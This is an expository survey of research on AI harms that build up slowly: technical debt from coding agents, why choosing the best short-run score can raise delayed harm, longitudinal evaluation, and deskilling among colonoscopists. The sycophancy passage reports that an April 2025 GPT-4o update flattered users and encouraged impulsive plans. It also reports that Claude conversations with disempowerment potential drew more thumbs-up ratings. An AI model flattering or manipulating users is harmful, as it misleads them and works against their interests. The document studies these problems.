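# Detecting Harms from AI That Build Up Slowly

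## How harm can build up after an evaluation ends

Most tests that developers run before releasing an AI system cover only one question, one programming task, or one conversation. Some kinds of damage take longer to appear. A program that an AI system edits every week can become harder to change. A doctor who relies on an AI tool can get out of practice, and someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may come to depend on it. Researchers who study slow harms from AI try to learn how such damage arises, how much of it there is, and how to detect it without waiting months for it to appear. They take much of their method from older fields with the same problem, such as reliability engineering and clinical trials.

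Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in the Repo*, tested 23 AI coding setups, some of them agents that can edit and run files on their own, on a C++ project with a widely used function called `add`. They asked each setup to make `add` work for whole numbers, then for two kinds of decimal number, then for very large whole numbers. Seventeen of the 23 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. All the unit tests passed. A single generic definition would also have passed them, and it would have covered types nobody had asked for yet. With separate copies, each new type needs another copy and another change to the library's interface, and an agent that sees the existing copies may well add another.

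Four near-identical lines are not a serious problem, and the structural check they failed reflects its designers' view of good code, not a measured cost. Measuring the cost requires doing later work on the code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, had agents rewrite parts of real projects, kept the versions that passed the existing tests, and then gave agents the same follow-on task on the agent-written and human-written code. In 12 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark, the agents succeeded less often on agent-written code, by as much as 13.1 percentage points. However, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, found no measurable disadvantage once the inherited code passed all earlier tests. The mechanism is therefore easy to demonstrate, but the typical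 size of its effect is disputed.

### Horizon, accumulation and delay

The *evaluation horizon* is the length of use that a test covers, measured in time or number of steps. For the `add` project, it was three steps. An *accumulating harm* is damage that grows by small amounts with continued use. A *delayed effect* appears only after the evaluation horizon, whether or not it builds up gradually. Whether an effect counts as delayed therefore depends on the test, since a long enough horizon would include it.

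In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between first-order effects, a system's immediate outputs, and second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of using it. They argue that static benchmarks may obscure failures that appear only in deployment or over longer periods. A test can fall short because of which effects it measures or because its horizon, the length of time it covers, is too short.

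Rare failures differ from harms that accumulate. If a system fails once in a thousand uses, and each use is independent of the last, the failure is as likely on the first day as on the three-hundredth. Its hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far, stays constant. Testers can find such a failure by running more trials side by side, since 3,000 independent trials have about a 95% chance of producing it at least once. Adding trials doesn't help in the same way with a harm that accumulates, because 600 tests of five steps each also total 3,000 steps without showing what happens after step five.

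Accumulating harms also differ from failures on new kinds of input. A chatbot that answers medical questions well in English but badly in Welsh would fail on its first day if anyone asked in Welsh, and the remedy is to test it with a wider range of questions. An accumulating harm can develop even when the requests stay the same, because the system's earlier actions change the code, the user or the surroundings.

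### Four ways past a short test

In the simplest case, harm builds up steadily. If each step of use removes 1% of the remaining quality, about 95% of the original quality is left after 5 steps and about 37% after 100. Real cases may not follow such a smooth curve, but *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight rounds of extension.

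Random variation makes the early part of such a decline hard to detect. If quality varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100, telling a one-point drop from chance takes about 1,600 runs in each of two groups, by the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching a real drop). A five-point drop takes about 65 runs per group, and the 63-point drop at step 100 takes only a few. Even a team that detects the five-point drop after five steps cannot predict later quality from it. Quality of 95% at that point is consistent with losing 1% of the remaining quality at each step, which leaves 37% after 100 steps, or with losing one full point at each step, which leaves nothing. It is also consistent with an initial loss that stops growing at step five.

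Damage can also build up without any visible effect until it crosses a threshold. For example, a program might fail to release one megabyte of memory after each task on a machine with a thousand megabytes free. It would complete every task in a 900-task test and crash soon after. More trials of the same length would not reveal the problem, but a tester who measured free memory instead of completed tasks would see it within minutes.

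Human skill may behave in a similar way. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed radiation oncology staff through their first year of routine work with an AI tool that drafts treatment plans. Planning became 15% faster and clinicians reported more confidence, but after a few months some were making remarks like "My intuition is rusting." The researchers call such changes *asymptomatic effects*, meaning shifts in behavior that standard performance metrics miss, and they report that these later became lasting loss of skill. Their evidence comes from interviews, workshops and sessions in which clinicians thought aloud while working, so it is closer to testimony than to a measurement of ability. It does suggest why a dashboard could miss the loss. As long as the tool's drafts are sound, a fading skill has no effect that anyone measures, and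 the harm would appear only when someone has to plan without the tool.

A hidden fault can cause harm later without growing. In a scheduling library, one of the projects that Pan and colleagues studied, an agent had to make old code run under Python 3. The human developer had solved this with a definition that covered the whole file, while the agent repaired only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later changes to the project then added code that relied on the file-wide definition. When the agent next had to add a small feature for weekday ranges, it succeeded on the developer's version, but on its own version 8 of 10 tests failed, with errors in code unrelated to the feature. The effect was delayed, but the harm did not accumulate, because the fault was complete from the time of the agent's repair. A longer test catches such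 a fault only if it includes the change that triggers it.

The last route is feedback, in which the system changes the conditions it later faces. Another project from Pan and colleagues provides a small example. An agent wrote a function that split text into lines but mistakenly dropped the line endings. When asked next to extend a related part of the program, the agent read its own faulty logic, copied it, and failed. The same agent passed when given the same request on the developers' code. A test of the first task alone would have caught the original mistake but not its effect on the second task.

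Pan and colleagues ran this comparison on 100 sequences of three tasks, starting each task after the first once from the developers' code and once from the agent's own. On average, the agents' success rate was 4.0 points lower on the second task and 7.2 points lower on the third when they started from their own code. Feedback would produce a widening gap like this, but two measurements cannot establish the shape of the trend, and most of the gap came from earlier failures that nobody had repaired.

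Feedback matters because it can look like steady build-up at first. If the first step does one point of damage and each later step does 10% more than the one before, the total after five steps is 6 points, close to the 5 points of the steady case. After 25 steps, the total is 98 points, compared with 22 in the steady case. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?* that something similar happens to people, because someone who acts on distorted beliefs ends up in situations that reflect the distortion, and repeated instances compound. They offer this as reasoning and did not follow individuals over time to test it.

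### Why choosing the best short-run score can make things worse

Developers usually build many versions of an AI system, score them on short tests and release the one that scores best. If the traits that raise short-term scores also tend to increase delayed harm, this selection increases delayed harm even though nobody wants it.

A simple model shows by how much. Give each of *K* variants a short-run score *S* and a delayed cost *D*, both in standard deviations from the average variant, and let *r* be the correlation between the two. If *S* and *D* follow a joint normal distribution, then

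$$D = rS + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E$$

where *E* is random variation, with an average of zero, that has nothing to do with *S*. The developer picks the variant with the highest *S*. That choice carries no information about *E*, so *E* still averages zero in the winner, and

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{winner}}] = r \times m_K$$

where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 10 draws it is about 1.54, and for 100 about 2.51. With *r* = 0.3 the winner's expected delayed cost is therefore about 0.46 standard deviations above average when *K* = 10, and about 0.75 when *K* = 100. A variant picked at random would sit at zero. In the case of 100 variants, the winner has roughly a 78% chance of being worse than average on delayed cost. The returns to further search diminish (1,000 variants give 0.97), but they do not stop.

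The 0.3 is an invented figure, used for illustration. The calculation assumes that the variants are independent draws from one population, that the developer selects on the short-run score alone, and that the correlation holds among the very best scorers as well as the middling ones. Whether three quarters of a standard deviation is serious or trivial depends on how much the variants differ in delayed harm.

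The effect of selection depends mainly on the sign of *r*. If *r* is zero, selection does no harm. If it is −0.3, keeping the best of 100 lowers the expected delayed harm by 0.75. A negative *r* is quite plausible where a single underlying competence drives both numbers. For example, among the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues compared, the one that passed the most tests also concentrated the least complexity in overgrown functions.

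Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that had "disempowerment potential", the risk of leading users to false beliefs, to value judgments that are not really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. They found severe potential in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. This suggests that a developer who selected for thumbs-up ratings would also select for this risk. However, the study mainly rated the potential for harm, and a risky conversation may not lead to harm.

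According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Standard evaluations generally looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the evaluation and trial results, and the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The episode shows a developer trusting short-term results over a warning that turned out to be right, though the harm was not slow, since OpenAI noticed the problem within days and withdrew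 the update. If the harm had taken six months to appear, the same procedure would still have approved the model, and OpenAI would not have corrected it so quickly.

### Proposals for longer tests

In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that current methods cannot account for harms that develop through repeated interaction, such as manipulation, over-reliance and unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. They fault existing tests for being static, for assuming that all users are alike, and for scoring a model's text rather than its effect on people. In their example, a student talks to an AI companion every day for months, and the student's decisions and emotional habits shift even though each reply would pass a safety check.

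They propose building test scenarios around what users are trying to do, measuring changes in the users themselves, and combining controlled studies, chat logs and simulated users. They also suggest that once experiments with people have linked a pattern in a model's replies to a human outcome, developers could screen for that pattern with a cheap static test. The pattern would serve as a surrogate, a short-run measure used in place of a long-run outcome.

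An interactive test can still be short, since twenty exchanges in one sitting amount to an hour of use. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes elapsed time. It defines longitudinal effects as impacts that grow, or only appear, as the period of interaction lengthens, and a session as one uninterrupted stretch of conversation. If a user mentions signs of depression ten times in one session, they may just be curious about the subject. The same ten remarks spread over ten weekly sessions may point to a more dangerous pattern. The amount of text is about the same in both cases, so a test that counts only words or turns cannot distinguish them.

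Mitchell and colleagues call for measures of how users' behavior shifts, datasets that follow people over long periods, and training methods that penalize a decline in users' well-being. They also acknowledge obstacles to this research. Randomized trials can isolate causes, but they typically last weeks and lose participants. Field studies capture natural use but don't establish causes, and the companies that run the chatbots hold most of the data. Simulated users are safe and cheap, but they behave less realistically over long stretches and cannot reveal a risk that is absent from the simulator's training data.

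Both papers argue for a kind of test but report no results from one. Ibrahim and colleagues give no example of an interactive evaluation catching a harm that a static one missed. The ten remarks about depression are a thought experiment, and Mitchell and colleagues do not show that any measure taken from early conversations predicts how a user fares months later. Their argument that single sessions can miss slow harm is logically sound, since a test cannot record what happens after it ends. Only measurement can establish how often such harm occurs and whether the proposed tests would detect it in time.

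## Code that becomes harder to change

Programmers use the term *technical debt* for the future work created when a change to software meets an immediate need but makes later changes harder. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992. In the metaphor, a shortcut is a loan, the extra effort it adds to each later change is the interest, and cleaning up the code repays the principal. Technical debt is in the source code, unlike faults that build up while a program runs, such as steadily growing memory use.

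*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of technical debt as "an actual or contingent liability". The liability is contingent because a clumsy function makes extra work only if someone has to change it. Inspecting the code can therefore show only that a debt may exist.

Like other slow harms, technical debt may stay the same size until somebody fixes it, or it may compound through feedback. This can happen because whoever works in disordered code tends to add more disorder.

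### Agents that extend their own code

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. In one problem, an agent first writes a command-line tool that searches Python files for pieces of text. It must then add support for JavaScript and C++, followed by searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it later.

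At each checkpoint the agent starts a fresh session with only the new specification and the files it left behind. The specification defines what the program must do but not how to organize its code, and the agent never sees the tests. Some earlier benchmarks replace the agent's code with a clean solution between steps, which erases its early design choices before they can cause problems.

Orlanski and colleagues score the code in two ways. *Erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of points where the code branches. Each function *f* gets a mass that also reflects its length in source lines (SLOC):

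$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\text{total mass of functions with CC} > 10}{\text{total mass of all functions}}$$

A program might have one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and three functions with complexity 5 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and each small one has a mass of 5 × √25 = 25, so erosion is 200/275, or 0.73. The cutoff at 10 makes the score change abruptly in small programs. If the large function had complexity 10, erosion would be zero, and one more branch would raise erosion to 110/185, or 0.59.

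The other score, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that either match a list of wasteful patterns or duplicate other code in the program.

None of the 15 models passed every test for any problem from beginning to end. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Over the course of a problem, the average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. Most of the added verbosity came from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%.

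Programs usually grow more complex as they gain features, whoever writes them. To compare human code with the agents' code, Orlanski and colleagues scored 473 open-source Python projects, using up to 30 saved changes (*commits*) from each. The human projects averaged 0.34 on erosion and 0.19 on verbosity, while the agents' code averaged 0.68 and 0.44. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects, but it grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code.

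The difference in erosion level looks reliable, since small hobby projects and major frameworks had nearly the same erosion (0.33 and 0.37). The difference in growth rate is harder to interpret because one checkpoint adds a whole feature to a young program, while one commit may change a few lines of a large one. Erosion per step might well rise faster in this benchmark even if people did the work. The study did not have people write the same 36 programs, which would have been the direct comparison.

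Better instructions improved the code at the start, but its quality then usually declined at about the same rate as without them. The researchers tested two prompts on three OpenAI models, one that listed bad habits to avoid and one that made the agent write a plan first. The list of bad habits cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT-5.3 Codex. Only GPT-5.4 with that list ended with better code than it began with.

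The prompts also raised the cost of a checkpoint by 12% on average. The share of checkpoints that agents fully passed fell by 2.4 percentage points with the list and 3.6 with the plan.

Starting with less erosion still helps when the code keeps getting worse. Erosion rose by an average of 0.026 per checkpoint across the benchmark. At that rate, GPT-5.5 would take more than ten checkpoints to lose its improvement of 0.28, and no problem in the benchmark has more than eight. The same improvement would matter much less in a project that goes through hundreds of changes.

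Newer models score only slightly higher. In early December 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best strict score on the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, passing 16.3% of checkpoints, compared with 14.8% for GPT-5.5. A strict pass requires the agent to pass all tests from earlier checkpoints as well as the new ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on the new tests alone, 32.1%. The leaderboard did not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

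On the leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra's best run had a verbosity of 0.16, compared with 0.32 for GPT-5.5, but its erosion was higher, at 0.56 compared with 0.49. Raising Claude Opus 5.5's effort from medium to a higher setting lowered its erosion from 0.70 to 0.50 but cost about four times as much per checkpoint. These structural scores are averages over whole runs, so they do not show whether newer models have slowed the decline from one checkpoint to the next.

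### The same task on two versions of the code

None of these scores shows that the next change will be harder to make. Agents passed the core tests at 64.6% of first checkpoints and 35.5% of last ones, but that may be because the last checkpoints are harder. Researchers can separate the effect of the code from the difficulty of the task by giving the same agent the same task on two versions of a program.

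Patel and colleagues built such pairs from four existing benchmarks of real programming tasks. For the agent-written version, they deleted the contents of functions, had an agent fill them in again, and kept only results that passed every existing test.

GLM 4.7 had the largest loss on agent-written code, 13.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are long and often involve several files. On the same tasks, GPT-5 did 0.8 points better with agent-written code. Some of the other figures are based on very few cases, such as GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points on another benchmark, which amounts to two tasks out of 16. The average across the 16 pairings of model and benchmark was a loss of about 3.8 points.

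In 454 cases, the agent succeeded when it inherited one version of the code but not the other. The successful version was the human-written one in 64% of these cases and the agent-written one in the rest. If authorship made no difference, the split should be close to even, so the disadvantage of inheriting agent-written code is probably real, although each agent ran each task only once per version.

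Patel and colleagues then looked for features of the code that predicted which version would fail. One predictor was a change in how the code handled bad input or errors. For example, an agent's code might return an empty value where the human code had raised an error. When there was such a change, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high. Cyclomatic complexity and three other standard measures of the rewritten functions did not predict which version would fail. Using a language model as judge, the researchers traced about a fifth of the failures they examined to a change in handling bad input or errors, but they could not explain most of the others.

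This weakens the case for treating erosion as a measure of cost, but not conclusively, because Patel and colleagues compared small rewrites of the same functions, which can't differ much in complexity. A program that has been through eight rounds of additions may have a structure bad enough to affect cost.

Pan and colleagues used longer sequences of three tasks and did not require the agent's earlier work to be correct. They ran five coding systems on two models each, which gave 1,996 pairs of later tasks. Agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. To check for chance differences, the researchers ran the first task twice from identical code, and the results differed by 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

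The loss was larger, at 14 percentage points, when a task counted as a success only if all tests from earlier tasks also passed. The success rate fell from 33.6% on the developers' code to 19.6% on the agents' own.

Most of this came from mistakes that were already in the code. In about two thirds of the pairs, the agent's version failed some earlier test before the new task began. Agents weren't asked to fix these failures and rarely did, and only 1.9% of these tasks ended with every test passing. The old failures also made the new work harder. On the new task alone, agents scored 7.6 points lower than when they started from the developers' code.

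In 28% of the cases with old failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the next session started with work missing. This is a different problem from working code that is hard to change. Still, results on the new task were 4.4 points worse even when the inherited code ran but gave wrong answers.

Pan and colleagues found that the disadvantage disappears once the inherited code passes all earlier tests. This finding is based on the 619 pairs left after they removed tasks that earlier changes had already solved. In these pairs, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code under the stricter standard, with an interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. But the pairs come from sequences in which the agent had already succeeded, so they may provide little evidence about code that agents write when they are struggling.

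In both of these experiments an agent did the later work, whereas Borg and colleagues tested people. In late 2024, they had 76 participants add a feature to a Java web application, about half of them with an AI assistant such as GitHub Copilot. They then randomly assigned another 75 participants to extend either the AI-assisted or the unassisted code, without using AI themselves. About 95% of the participants were professional developers.

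Those who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for those who inherited unassisted code. The difference was not significant (p = 0.56), with a confidence interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for AI-assisted code. Scores for code quality and self-rated productivity did not differ significantly either.

This null result does not rule out a 38-minute delay, about a fifth of the usual time. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a fairly large effect, about two thirds of a standard deviation, but only a 17% chance of detecting a small one.

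Participants did, however, make an already complex function worse in 55% of the solutions that began with AI assistance, compared with 31% of the others. But they also removed complex functions more often from AI-assisted code (20% compared with 9%), and the overall quality scores were nearly equal.

### What could reconcile the results

The four experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Who did the later work | Tasks in a row | Did inherited code have to pass its tests? | Result |
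|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlanski and colleagues | Agents | 3 to 8 | No | Structure got worse in about three quarters of runs |
| Patel and colleagues | Agents | 2 | Yes | From 13.1 points worse to 6.2 points better on agent code |
| Pan and colleagues | Agents | 3 | No | 5.6 points worse overall, no measurable loss where earlier tests passed |
| Borg and colleagues | People without AI | 2 | Yes | No significant difference in time or quality |

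Test coverage explains part of the disagreement. A test suite covers only some of what a program does, so two versions can pass the same tests and still handle an unusual input differently. Patel and colleagues found their clearest signal in behavior the tests didn't cover. Similarly, in the scheduling library that Pan and colleagues describe, an agent's narrow repair passed two rounds of tests and broke in the third. The more thorough the tests, the more passing them reduces the extra work that later maintainers inherit.

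The two sets of agent results are also closer than they appear from their summaries. Pan and colleagues' favorable figure of 2.7 points includes results on old tests as well as new ones. On the new task alone, their agents did 1.1 points worse on their own code, with an interval from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 points better. The average loss in Patel and colleagues' pairings was also 3.8 points, which is at the edge of that interval. A true loss of two or three points in well-tested code would be consistent with both studies.

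Task size may explain some of the remaining difference, because an awkward design has more chances to interfere with a change that affects more of the program. In the sequences of Pan and colleagues, the developers' own solution typically changed 17 lines in one file. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, three of the four models did worse on SWE-Bench Pro, where the follow-on change involved about five files and 11 functions on average.

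Results also differed between models. GLM 4.7 did worse on agent-written code in all four benchmarks, while GPT-5 did slightly better on it in two. Pan and colleagues used newer models, which may write cleaner code or cope better with poor code. The experiments cannot separate these explanations because each agent inherited only its own code.

It also matters whether a person or an agent does the later work. A person may notice a strange piece of error handling and fix it in passing, where an agent would copy it. But a person may find it tiring to read thousands of duplicated lines that an agent can scan in seconds. The experiment by Borg and colleagues offers little guidance here, because a developer steered the assistant throughout the original work. None of these studies gave people code that agents had extended alone through many rounds, or followed developers long enough to learn whether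 relying on AI erodes the skill needed to repair code.

### Projects that adopted AI tools

Real projects last longer than any of these experiments, and several groups have studied their public histories. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied 806 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that had started using Cursor, an AI code editor. They identified these projects by a configuration file that Cursor users can add, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects without one. Their method, *difference-in-differences*, compares how much the adopters changed after adoption with how much the other projects changed over the same months.

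Adopters wrote three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Automated warnings about possible defects rose by 30% and total code complexity by 42%, and both stayed high. Code duplication did not change significantly.

Much of the increase came with the growth of the code, since a larger program has more warnings and more complexity. When He and colleagues controlled for program size and recent pace of work in a second model, adoption no longer had a significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. The 9% figure is the better estimate of how much more complex the code had become for its size.

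The second model also provides the most direct field evidence that debt slows later work. Projects with more complexity and more warnings later added fewer lines of code. But the estimated effect is too small to explain why the early gain in speed vanished, since complexity rose by 42% and would have had to rise roughly threefold to cancel the gain. He and colleagues think many developers probably became frustrated with the tool and used it less. Lines of code are also a doubtful measure of progress, since a team that is simplifying its program may add very few.

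A follow-up, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), studied projects that had begun to accept whole contributions from autonomous coding agents. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%. Among 401 projects with no trace of earlier AI editors, added lines rose by 77%. Another 117 projects that had already used AI editors showed no lasting gain in speed but a similar rise in complexity.

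Projects choose whether to adopt AI tools, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. He et al. matched projects on their activity over the preceding six months, and adopters and non-adopters had followed similar paths before adoption. But matching cannot account for plans that leave no public trace. A team about to build a large new feature may adopt an AI tool for that reason, and its code would have become more complex even without the tool.

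Agarwal and colleagues found such a warning sign in the projects that had used AI editors before agents, where complexity was already elevated two months before the first agent contribution. The agents cannot have caused that part of the increase. These projects had only 73 matches for comparison, so their estimates deserve less weight than those for the 401 projects that were new to AI.

The study could also understate the effect. Teams that add a configuration file may be unusually careful about quality, and some of the comparison projects probably used AI tools without leaving a trace. He et al. found larger increases in warnings and complexity where the people who had edited the Cursor files also made most of the commits. That pattern fits a causal effect, although teams that rely heavily on AI may differ from others in many ways.

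Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, avoided the question of adoption by following individual changes. They collected 302,600 commits explicitly marked as AI-authored from 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran automated checks on the code before and after each commit, then looked at whether any new problems remained in the latest version of the project.

About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Of the 484,366 problems introduced, 89% were *code smells*, which are features such as unused variables that don't break code but make it harder to maintain. The same commits fixed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed.

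Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the problems they could track were still present in the latest version. This share did not fall steadily with age. It was 21.3% for problems less than three months old, 28.2% for those between three and six months old, and 22.8% for those older than nine months. Developers may fix most problems early and leave the rest alone, but the older commits also came from different projects and earlier tools.

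The number of surviving problems grew from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. AI-authored commits multiplied over the same period, so the total would have risen even if the number of problems per commit had stayed constant. Liu and colleagues did not track human-written commits in the same way, so their study cannot show whether people leave fewer problems behind.

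### Does the cost compound?

The effort needed to change code can grow with each step without compounding, even though it may look like compounding. Suppose that every change has some chance of leaving a fault that nobody repairs, and that all faulty programs are equally hard to work on. The average effort will still rise with each step, because more and more programs contain a fault.

Pan and colleagues measured the gap at 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third. The agents' code failed earlier tests in about 57% of sequences when the second task began, and in about 78% when the third began. If every such failure lowered the success rate on the next task by the same 7.6 points, the gap would widen from about 4.3 points to about 6.0 without any fault getting worse. By this rough estimate, the increase in failures accounts for about half of the measured widening. The remaining 1.2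 points on the third task can't be distinguished from chance, since even the estimate for all tasks together has a margin of about 1.5 points on either side. Third tasks were also easier, so there were more successes to lose.

Most of the harm that researchers have measured so far therefore seems to come from mistakes that agents leave in the code, which later sessions inherit and seldom repair. If that is right, developers can prevent much of it by running all earlier tests after each change and fixing any failures before moving on.

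The evidence for compounding is weaker. Erosion keeps rising as agents extend their own code, but nobody has measured how much of the later failure it causes. He and colleagues found a link between complexity and slower work, but their estimate comes from projects that chose their own tools. Three tasks in a row are also too few to rule out technical debt that causes serious problems only after dozens of changes.

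Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) have published a plan for a study that covers a longer span, *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, but have no results yet. They will have agents redo fixes that human developers made before 2021 and compare how quickly technical debt builds up across successive releases. They plan to measure debt with automated analysis of the code, which could show that debt grows faster with agents, but testing how hard that code is to work on would take a separate experiment. The experiment could run paired tasks over dozens of steps and repair every failed test along the way. If the gap between agent-written and human-written code still widened, the code itself would be getting harder to change.

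## Skills that weaken with AI use

People who work with AI for months may do worse when they next have to work without it. Researchers call it *deskilling* when people lose an ability they once had. The obvious way to look for it is a *withdrawal test*, which measures how people perform after losing access to the AI they have been using. Low scores are hard to interpret because deskilling is only one of several possible causes.

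### What a low score without AI can mean

Suppose some trainees score 60 out of 100 on a test, practice with an AI tool for three months, and score 60 again without it. Other trainees practice without AI and improve from 60 to 70. The AI group kept its skill but missed the ten-point improvement that ordinary practice would have given it. If the AI group had instead fallen from 60 to 50 while the others stayed at 60, the gap would again be ten points, but it would reflect deskilling. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need a test before anyone uses the AI and a comparison group that never uses it.

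People may also keep a skill but try less hard. Someone who has just been getting instant answers from an AI may find it tedious to work out a problem and give up sooner. That reluctance might be gone by the next day, or as soon as people are paid for correct answers. Researchers cannot distinguish it from a loss of ability with a test given minutes after people lose access to the AI.

A drop in performance when a tool is taken away may simply show that the tool was useful. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls the difference a tool makes while in use its "tool-removal cost" and warns against reading it as skill loss. In Trattner's invented example, people learn to judge whether online claims are true. Those who practiced with AI and those who practiced alone both later score 70% without AI, while people who had no practice score 60%. Having the tool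 at hand adds 20 points, so users' scores would fall by that much without it, even though they had learned as much as people who practiced alone.

Even a well-controlled withdrawal test measures harm at only one moment. If the harm accumulates, people should lose more skill after longer use, which researchers could check by randomly assigning them to use AI for one month, six months or a year. Testing also has to continue after people stop using AI, because a doctor whose skills recover after a week without it has suffered much less harm than one who still performs worse after six months. Trattner suggests waiting one or two weeks before the main test, with later follow-ups for professional skills.

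### The dispute over colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for bowel growths called polyps. Some polyps, known as adenomas, can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterward. AI detection tools mark suspected polyps on the screen during the procedure.

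*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined only colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centers introduced an AI tool to 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

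*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists objections to the colonoscopy study published by other researchers. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they may have been hurrying. With only 19 doctors, a few who performed poorly over the winter could have moved the average. Two other measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, although a real loss of skill should have lowered them too.

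That last objection is weaker than it seems, because advanced growths are rarer and a study of this size could easily miss a change in them. The lack of a comparison group is more serious, because without centers that never introduced the tool, we can't know how detection rates would have changed over the same months. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, therefore treats the finding as a reason for further research and not as a demonstrated effect.

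*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial in Norway, in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies each, and seven were less experienced. Neither group did significantly worse in the last phase than in the first.

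| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Unassisted colonoscopies compared | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| Timing of the later measurement | While doctors were still using AI with other patients | After doctors had stopped using AI |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Rate before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%. Less experienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |

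The two results conflict less than they seem. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times the odds in the first, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that means anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The Polish interval covers falls of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so a true fall of two to five points would fit both studies. If every colonoscopy counts as an independent observation, a test of the difference between the two results gives a p-value of about 0.12, so chance could explain the difference.

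Pedersen and colleagues planned their trial to detect a five-point change. By a similar rough calculation, the trial had about a 90% chance of detecting a six-point fall in the experienced group, but only about a 35% chance of detecting a three-point one. The figures for the less experienced group are less certain. Three of its seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the group's interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 7.

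Timing could also explain part of the disagreement. The Polish doctors were switching between assisted and unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using the tool and then performed up to 260 colonoscopies each without it. If the Norwegians performed worse in the first few weeks, the average over the whole phase would hide it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. Comparing each doctor's first twenty unassisted procedures with later ones would test this directly, although the 13 doctors' early procedures would total only 260.

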